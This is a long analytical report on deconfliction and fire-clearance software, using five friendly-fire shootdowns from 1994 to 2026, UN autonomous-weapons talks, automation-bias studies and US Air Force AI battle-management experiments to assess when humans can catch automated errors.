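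### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument but left its legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Campaigners then asked the convention's review conference in November to start negotiating a binding protocol, with a one-year deadline, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

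The conference ended on 21 November with less than that. Experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so a few opponents can block a protocol. Some observers want states to consider a process outside the convention.

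Even a binding protocol might not cover most deconfliction software. The weapons under discussion select and attack targets themselves, so the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. That uncertainty is much smaller when the battery fires at a target a person has chosen, whether a person or software checked the airspace. A protocol would matter more for a system that chose a target, cleared its own path and fired. But a rule about human control over the choice of target would not settle who had accepted the risk to the helicopter.

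## Friendly-fire cases as tests of human and automated safeguards

In five incidents between 1994 and 2026, American and allied forces shot down eight of their own side's aircraft and killed 29 people. Where the facts are public, a person or a weapon system misidentified a friendly aircraft as an enemy aircraft or missile and fired at it. None of the five incidents was a failure of deconfliction software.

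Deconfliction software protects only the aircraft recorded as friendly. If an air defence crew mislabels a friendly jet as a missile, the jet becomes the target, and the software checks only for other aircraft in the interceptor's path. The incidents are still relevant to deconfliction because they show how flight plans, tracks and human checks can fail together, and clearance of fires depends on all three.

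### Northern Iraq, 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition operating from Turkey kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters on patrol there shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board (EurAsian Times, *Hornet Downs Eagles*). The passengers included coalition officers and Kurdish staff.

The Air Force's accident investigation traced the error to the plan. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered, but the Army crews flew there regularly and had long been entering before the sweep. That morning they had been inside for about 45 minutes when the fighters arrived, and the fighter pilots' orders did not mention that they would be there. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) calls this "practical drift", in which each unit adapts the rules to its own work until it can no longer use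 them to predict what other units will do.

IFF was the main automated safeguard. The fighters queried the helicopters in two modes. In one, the helicopters were answering with the code for flights outside the zone because nobody had told the Army crews to change it on entry. In the other, which was encrypted, the lead pilot got at most a momentary reply, and investigators could not fully explain why. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters earlier, but mountains then hid them, and a controller removed their symbols from the display at about the time the fighters arrived.

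The lead pilot flew past the helicopters and identified them as Hinds, the Soviet-built gunships that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look more like Hinds. His wingman reported seeing two aircraft, and the leader took this as agreement. The AWACS controllers did not intervene, although IFF replies had by then reappeared on their screens. About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missiles, and the helicopters were not threatening anyone.

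Defense Secretary William Perry summed up the official finding as four failures: the pilots misidentified the helicopters, the AWACS crew did not intervene, the task force had not integrated the helicopters into its operations, and IFF did not work. GAO reviewed the investigation in 1997 and noted that the investigators had not discussed the pilots' duty to report unknown aircraft to a senior officer aboard the AWACS. Such a report would have brought in another person before the shot.

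Better deconfliction would probably have helped more here than in any of the later incidents. If planners had put the helicopters' route and times into the same order as the fighter patrol, even a simple comparison of zones would have shown both in the same airspace at the same time. The fighter pilots would then have expected two friendly helicopters.

### Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose software sorts the objects it tracks into types such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets after the software misclassified them.

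On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for that category were broad enough to cover many missiles that Iraq was not known to have. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed without its crew realising. The battery had also not loaded the codes for one of the simpler IFF modes, which might have allowed it to identify the jet.

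The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little access to anyone else's air picture. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

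The inquiry also listed aircraft routing and airspace control measures among the contributing factors, so better deconfliction could have helped. If the battery's crew had known the aircraft's return route, they would have had a reason to doubt the classification. But the battery was largely cut off, so getting the route to them would have been difficult.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units had been keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

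If this account is right, the officer thought firing still needed human approval, when the system needed only a target and a ready launcher. The precaution therefore gave a person control of a switch, but not the one that determined whether the system would fire.

Deconfliction would have helped the F/A-18 less. Software could have detected that a supposed missile was flying where a friendly jet was due, but only if it had both the Patriot's track and the jet's current route. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that air defence systems were far from sharing and matching tracks as well as people tended to assume. It also criticised IFF's poor performance and recommended giving operators a larger role in the Patriot's largely automatic operation.

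### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths (roughly 20 to 40 m) behind a second jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

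The Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence but had operated with the group for only seven of the previous 45 days, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports from the Navy's investigation. The ship had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The group's air defence plan had not reached every unit, and it changed when the Houthis responded sooner than expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain.

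The equipment was also unreliable. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the shots, but it had been performing badly for weeks. The ship's IFF had intermittent faults that could make it show outdated data, omit Mode 5 replies, or fail to match replies with the tracks the ship shared with other units. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.

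The people on watch did not know about the IFF fault. The watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators saw them as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the screen showed no IFF reply, so the team mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

At 11:25 p.m. GMT, the minute the firing began, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile was. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, so some people may have tried to stop the engagement without the watch captain's order.

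The five-minute delay in ordering a halt was a serious failure, but it probably did not cause the loss of the first jet. By the time anyone raised the alarm, the missile that hit it had been launched or was about to be. Both launches came within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have stopped the second. The delay mattered more for the third jet, which the crew had targeted, and for any other aircraft still waiting to land.

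The investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". They added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The captain had low situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. Task & Purpose reported that the investigators also thought physical and psychological factors might have impaired the watch team's understanding.

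The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives a narrower explanation. It attributes the incident to too little training together, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16, although a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Someone who read only the summary might therefore conclude that better training would be enough. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use, and begun 15 training initiatives.

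Better deconfliction could have shown the cruiser's watch team that some jets were still in the air, since a carrier's crew has to know how many aircraft it has launched and how many have landed. Software could also have marked the approach to the carrier as a route in use and prompted the team to call the carrier before firing along it. But the call would have taken time, and a real anti-ship missile may also head for the carrier.

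### Kuwait, 2026

On the third day of the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms the mistake and puts the time at 11:03 p.m. Eastern Time on 1 March, or 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation.

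The statement did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites Wall Street Journal sources who said that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Janes called the single-fighter claim uncorroborated.

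Later evidence also points to a fighter. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação*, reports that experts who examined images of the incident thought an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets. But Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, describes air defence operators who misread a cluttered radar picture and engaged the jets. Both accounts could be true if a controller on the ground directed the fighter, though no official has said so publicly.

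No official explanation seems to have followed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire but gives no cause. The Pentagon inspector general's report of September 2026 assessed losses between April and June, so it did not cover the shootdown. Friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15Es lost in the campaign.

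Janes reports that Iranian pilots have claimed their low-level raid on a base in Kuwait confused the defenders. The pilots have an interest in taking credit, but crewed Iranian aircraft were a real threat that week. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* reports that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers that same week. A Kuwaiti pilot therefore could not assume that every jet in the area was friendly.

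New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* raises the question of whether all three jets failed to answer IFF queries. Three independent failures are very unlikely. If each transponder had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. A shared cause is more plausible, such as wrong codes, a fault in the equipment sending the query, or a shooter who never sent one. There is no public evidence that AI, or any automatic classification, chose the target, although the article presents the shootdown as a warning about AI.

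It is therefore too early to judge whether better deconfliction would have saved the jets. If the Kuwaiti side never received the jets' route, sharing it might have prevented the shootdown. If the shooter had the route and fired anyway, the failure was in identifying the jets or controlling the weapon. An inquiry would also need to establish who first labelled the jets as hostile and who, if anyone, approved the shots.

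### What the shooters did not know

In each incident with a public explanation, people on the same side had information about the aircraft that could have corrected the mistake, but the information did not reach the people controlling the weapon in time.

| Aircraft | Mistaken for | Origin of the mistake | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Black Hawks, 1994 | Iraqi gunships | A pilot's visual identification | The AWACS crew, who had tracked them |
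| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Patriot software | Its base, which was expecting it back |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Patriot software | Staff who had its mission plan |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missile | A watch team with faulty IFF | The carrier where it was about to land |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | Not public | US staff who had their mission plan |

The Black Hawks are the clearest case of aircraft missing from a plan. The Super Hornets were in a plan, but it changed during the evening, and part of it never reached everyone. In deconfliction software, an outdated plan can do as much harm as a missing one.

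A wrong classification can spread whether a person or a computer made it. In 1994 the wingman fired after his leader had identified the helicopters as Hinds. In 2003 the Patriot crews accepted the software's classification. In both cases the next person in the chain seemed to confirm the classification but added little or no new evidence.

Unknown equipment faults are especially dangerous because they change how likely it is that a contact that fails to answer IFF is hostile. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of unidentified contacts approaching a ship are missiles and the rest are friendly jets. Missiles never answer IFF, and friendly jets fail to answer 2% of the time. A contact from which the ship receives no reply then has a 72% chance of being a missile. If a fault on the ship makes it miss 80% of friendly replies, that chance is only 6%.

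Suppose also that shooting down a friendly jet would kill two people, and that failing to shoot at a real missile would kill 20 on average. Firing then kills fewer people on average if the chance of a missile is above about 9%. A captain who believed the IFF was working would fire, and one who knew about the fault would hold fire, even though both weighed the risk the same way. So telling the next watch about a fault may do more to prevent a shootdown than telling it to be careful.

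Belonging to the same country, or even sharing a network, does not ensure that the people who need a piece of information have it. The F-15s and Black Hawks in 1994 belonged to the same country, and the Gettysburg and the Truman belonged to the same strike group. The problem is more obvious between allies who do not share an air picture, and the Kuwait shootdown may turn out to be an example. The Tornado case also involved allies, since an American battery shot down a British jet.

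### Would a person or more automation have prevented them?

These incidents show that having a person in the chain does not always prevent such errors. In 1994, people controlled every step, had several minutes to act and could see the helicopters, but they still fired. The Gettysburg's captain himself made the decision to fire.

But these incidents cannot show how often people prevent such errors. When an operator notices that a supposed missile is a friendly jet and holds fire, there is no wreckage and usually no public inquiry. The third Super Hornet may be an example, although published accounts do not explain why the crew did not fire. To measure the value of a human check, an armed force would need to record the misclassifications people caught as well as those they missed.

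As with clearance of fires, a human check helps most when the person has separate evidence. Suppose software wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile. An operator with an independent source who misses 1 in 100 of these errors would reduce the rate to 1 in 100,000. An operator who sees only the same screen and accepts nine out of ten errors would reduce it only to 90 in 100,000. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and little outside information, which put it much closer to the second operator's position.

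The 2003 shootdowns are strong evidence against firing automatically on one system's classification, although some argue that more automation would do better because computers do not get tired or misread a silhouette. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of that war, while the Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. If software mistook 1 in 10,000 of those sorties for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

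Automated systems can also share a fault. The IFF software problem found after the Gettysburg shootdown affected many ships, whereas a tired watch team affects only one. Another ship with the same software would have had the same fault.

Automation would have been more useful for checking the evidence. A ship's computer could regularly query friendly aircraft whose positions it knows. If each normally fails to answer 5% of the time, three in a row would fail to answer by chance once in 8,000 tries, so the computer could warn the watch that the fault was probably on the ship. Software could also compare every supposed enemy with flight plans, landing counts and recently lost friendly tracks. In 1994, such a comparison could have alerted the AWACS crew that two helicopters had disappeared from the display near the fighters' contact.

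Designers would then have to decide whether a match with a friendly plan should block the shot or only produce a warning. A block might have saved the Super Hornet, but it would also protect any enemy missile that flew along the carrier's approach route, whether by chance or by design. A warning leaves the captain free to fire, but a watch team under attack might overlook it.

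## Whether people can catch the software's mistakes

A warning on a screen, or a rule that an officer must approve each shot, protects a helicopter crew only if someone can find and correct the software's mistake before the shell arrives. That person needs time, information from outside the software, the skill to interpret it, the authority to act on it, and a workload that leaves some attention free.

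Having one of these does not make up for lacking another. An officer who can radio a drone's operator has independent information, but that doesn't help if the call takes a minute and the shell lands in 40 seconds. An officer who has only worked with jets may see a small drone turn and not realise that it has lost its link and is heading home. Someone who spots an error may also have to wait for another person to order a halt, as on the USS Gettysburg.

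### A time budget

Suppose the software has cleared an artillery battery to fire, and a helicopter then turns towards the line of fire. A radar measures the new course 60 seconds before the helicopter would meet the shells. The times in this table are invented for illustration.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The radar data reach the officer's screen as an alert | 10 s |
| The officer notices the alert | 5 s |
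| The officer works out what is happening | 15 s |
| The officer decides what to do | 10 s |
| The instruction reaches the pilot by radio | 10 s |
| The helicopter moves clear | 15 s |
| Total | 65 s |

The helicopter gets clear 5 s too late. The officer has a screen, a radio and the right to intervene, but not enough time for a veto to work.

Cutting the average to 55 s would not be enough, because the steps take longer on some days than on others. If the total varied around 55 s with a standard deviation of 10 s, it would still exceed 60 s about 31% of the time.

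Stopping the guns is quicker than moving the helicopter. It takes 50 s in the same time budget, if the order reaches the battery as fast as it would reach the pilot. Whether that is soon enough depends on where the helicopter will cross the shells' path. In the earlier example, a shell reached the drone's height near the guns 6 s after firing, so stopping the guns 10 s before the helicopter crossed there would be enough. Near the target, shells already in the air would keep arriving for most of a minute after the guns stopped.

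These times are too long for the earlier example of a drone in the shell's path. Under human approval, the drone had to start turning within 39 s of the battery's request. Allowing 10 s for the radio leaves the officer 29 s, but noticing, understanding and deciding take 30 s. Under human supervision, the software gave the officer a ten-second countdown, which would run out before the officer had understood the alert. To give officers a real veto, a programme therefore has to time its own staff and set the countdown to suit them.

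An earlier warning would help, but NASA's tests with airline traffic showed that looking further ahead makes a larger share of alerts false. Each false alert takes up some of the officer's attention.

### Too many alerts

If five alerts arrive each minute and each takes an officer 20 s to handle, every minute brings 100 s of work. After ten minutes, 50 alerts have arrived and the officer has dealt with 30. The newest will wait almost seven minutes, several times as long as a howitzer shell takes to land.

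A second officer would bring the load down to 83% of their combined time, which may still be too much. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in a simulation while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their performance and their awareness of the situation fell significantly. The results suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. By that measure, one officer can handle two of these alerts a minute, and five alerts a minute need three officers. The threshold comes from one simulated task, so a division should treat it as a starting point for its own tests.

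An overloaded officer can keep up by spending 12 seconds on each alert instead of 20. The officer would probably save that time by doing less to understand the problem, but the log would still record a human approval for every shot.

### Experiments with imperfect aids

Even people with enough time may stop looking for errors once they rely on a machine. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested this with experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions with controllers. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the conflict-detection software was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without it.

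One simulated conflict is not enough to estimate a general error rate. But all the participants were fully qualified controllers, so experience alone does not seem to solve the problem.

An aid can make people worse at checking and still improve the overall result. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers working alone detect 90% of conflicts. The software detects 99%, and controllers who rely on it notice only half of those it misses. Together they detect 99.5%, so they miss five conflicts in every 1,000. A planner who assumed that controllers would still catch 90% of the software's misses would expect them to miss only one.

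With these figures, the aid stops being useful if it detects fewer than 80% of conflicts. The threshold was a little lower in real studies. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined results from 20 of them in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) and found that people did worse with an aid than with none when its reliability was below about 70%.

People may also learn to ignore alerts if many are false, and the earlier calculation showed that most can be false even when the software is accurate. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this "cry-wolf" effect in radar data around 497 alerts recorded at five control facilities. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with higher false-alert rates were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. Controllers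 often acted before the alert came.

The result was probably good because the controllers were already watching the traffic and the alert was only a backup. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, studied student pilots who did a task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with them less and did better at the other task. An officer who clears fires while answering telephones is in much the same position as the students.

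A faulty system can be a burden even when it gives few alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 conflict alerts issued over 11 months in West African upper airspace, about one a day. Experts judged 313 of them false. The false alerts arose partly because the system misaligned position data from different sensors. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% reported a higher workload and 38% said they were less aware of the situation. These effects are self-reported. A division that combines radar tracks with drones' broadcasts could easily have the same alignment problem.

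Military researchers have worried about automation bias for decades. Cummings argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people should take an active part in military command decisions because decision aids can't be perfectly reliable. She also warned that automation can erode the skills and awareness this requires.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how far 9,000 adults in nine countries would accept a machine's advice. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, and identifying aircraft is a different task from keeping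 friendly traffic apart. If the pattern also holds for officers, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them worse at checking an AI system's advice.

### The DASH and MASH experiments

The US Air Force has recently tested how its crews work with software that proposes actions. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams write the tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle, try them in simulated combat. The tools mainly choose weapons and plan attacks, so DASH does not test deconfliction, but its crews, like an officer clearing fires, have to judge a machine's proposal under time pressure.

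At the first event, in April 2025, American and Canadian crews worked with their existing tools and then faced similar scenarios with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that decisions became seven times faster on average. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did and made about as many errors. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the crews used the software second.

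DASH 2, an Air Force experiment in July 2025, tested software that matches weapons to targets. Staff working by hand produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. But in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, described the recommendations as 16 times faster. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither includes the time a person would need to check the plans.

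Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on Ohlund's team, said some of the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. An officer would notice at once if software sent a tank on an air mission, but an infrared-guided missile looks reasonable until someone checks the forecast. Claude blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to improve. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that he still thought a person would have to decide at some point that "this is the right thing to do".

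Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software's error rates were similar to people's. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and he said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. So one fault had made at least a fifth of that company's recommendations invalid. An officer who compared several of those would have found that they agreed, because they shared the same fault.

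Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 20 s each, one officer would need over 33 hours to review 6,000 solutions, so keeping pace with the software would take 34 officers. In practice, nobody would review them all. The software ranked its solutions, and an officer could review the top three for each problem in about 20 minutes, but would then be relying on the ranking to discard the other 99%. If the software had failed to account for the clouds, all three top-ranked solutions to a problem might use infrared, which clouds can block.

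In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British crews had to produce complete plans, such as how to strike a distant target or move aircraft to new bases. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The software took under a minute, and people took about 19 minutes.

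Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force judged the plans itself. The judges were knowledgeable, but they came from the organisation that was promoting the tools. The conditions also put the human crews at a disadvantage. Ohlund said that the organisers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Crews had to absorb about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and one participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool, by contrast, had rewritten the data so that its software could read them. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how trained staff perform at their usual work. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations.

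The 97% figure also does not show whether the software could now cope with clouds. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said some of the machine's proposals were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust. Trusting a useful tool is sensible, but it can also make people check the proposals less carefully. When 30% of proposals are faulty, a crew sees a bad one every few minutes and stays alert. When only 3% are faulty, the crew may see more than 30 good proposals before a bad one, so it has less reason to look closely.

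In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One kind recommended possible actions, another matched weapons to them and a third built the plan. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that it could now complete five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, and developers had been changing the tools to suit the team.

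Checking matters more when tools are linked, because each tool uses the previous one's output. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, the final plan would be right only about 91% of the time. The Air Force did not report what share of plans were viable for MASH. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that data analysis was still under way. A Space Force officer led the crew in another DASH that followed, and the Air Force announced the results in September 2026. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes a researcher's view that well-designed software can free an operator's attention, but gives no performance figures.

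The Air Force has not published the share of faulty proposals that crews caught in any of these events, which is the most important number for assessing human control. It may have the data to calculate it. Researchers from its 711th Human Performance Wing recorded workload and how crews worked with the software during DASH 2, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

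### Interfaces and training

A screen can help an officer find a mistake in seconds. If it shows that a drone's position is 20 s old, the officer knows to call the operator before trusting it. The officer can't tell that the position is out of date if the symbol looks the same at 2 s and 20 s.

In DASH 2 the tools often explained their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this gave battle managers more confidence. But an explanation can also make a bad proposal more convincing. Software that had overlooked the clouds would still justify choosing the infrared missile by its range and warhead. A list of what the software had not considered, such as weather or aircraft on secret missions, would be more useful because the officer would then know what to check.

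Narrow tasks are also easier to check. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that with limited uses people can still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. An officer can probably judge whether one shell will miss one helicopter, but few could do the same for a plan involving forty aircraft.

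Software should rank alerts by how long the officer has left to act. Suppose a shell would hit a drone in 60 s, and moving the drone takes 55 s. Another shell would hit a helicopter in 40 s, and holding that fire takes 15 s. A list ordered by time to collision puts the helicopter first, but the officer must act within 5 s to save the drone and within 25 s to protect the helicopter. An officer who can deal with both should therefore start with the drone. If there is time for only one, the helicopter crew's lives should come first, so the ranking must also reflect the commander's priorities. Ranking doesn't help with conflicts the software misses, because they aren't on the list.

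Some experimental evidence supports exposing people to an aid's failures during training. Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested 24 people on a simulated industrial process in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The training did not remove the problem entirely, and the sample was small.

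Armies could hide known errors in exercises, much as airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. This would measure how often officers catch mistakes. If they caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 66% and 90%. Staff should also practise with the software switched off, since they may have to return to procedural control at short notice.

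### When the person and the machine disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German investigators' 2004 report describes a controller in Zurich working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had shut down the main telephone system and the visual conflict warnings on his display. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw a warning about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him.

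The controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, known as TCAS, issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian pilots kept following the controller and the cargo pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions on his screen.

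If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other. The investigators found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow it even if a controller says otherwise.

That rule works because TCAS units on the two aircraft exchange fresh data and choose opposite directions. Clearance software may have only a half-minute-old report of a drone's position, while the drone's operator knows where it is now. A safer rule before a shot is to hold fire if either the software or a person objects, until a commander settles the objection. This would delay some safe shots. If the software and the officer each wrongly objected to 5% of them, independently of each other, almost 10% would have to wait. The commander would therefore need a short deadline, and a deputy who could decide if the commander missed it.

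Once an aircraft has to move, its pilot should receive instructions from only one source. If the software sends a turn directly to a drone while an officer orders a different one by radio, the instructions conflict, as they did before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, when one crew received a controller's order to descend and a collision-avoidance alert to climb.

### Automatic action at the last moment

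In some emergencies, it is better for software to act without waiting for a person. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US F-16 fighters compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When the jet has barely enough room left to avoid hitting the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb. The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014 and later added it to the F-35.

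In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor, in another jet, repeatedly called on him to recover. The instructor had the information and skill to stop the dive but no way to control the student's aircraft. The aircraft's automatic system pulled it out of the dive.

The designers made it a higher priority to avoid harming the aircraft or interfering with the mission than to prevent collisions. The system therefore acts so late that an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, and the pilot can override it. This matters because pilots reject automation they fear. The War Zone reports that in a DARPA test of AI assistants for fighter cockpits, one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

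The system also has an easier problem than deconfliction software, because the ground does not move and an unnecessary climb seldom hurts anyone. When a shell's path conflicts with a helicopter's, the helicopter may turn, and holding fire may endanger infantry who are waiting for the shell.

The nearest equivalent for artillery would be a device that blocks a gun when fresh data show a crewed aircraft in the shell's path. It would do much less than Arrol's proposed link between every gun and aircraft, because it could only hold fire briefly and would never rank one mission above another. The delay would still matter, because a helicopter flying at 60 m/s, with the 1 km margin from NATO's sample matrix, would block its part of the line for at least 33 s. The ground commander may have good reason to accept a smaller margin when troops are in contact, so the device would need an override, and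 the battery would have to know in advance who may order the override.
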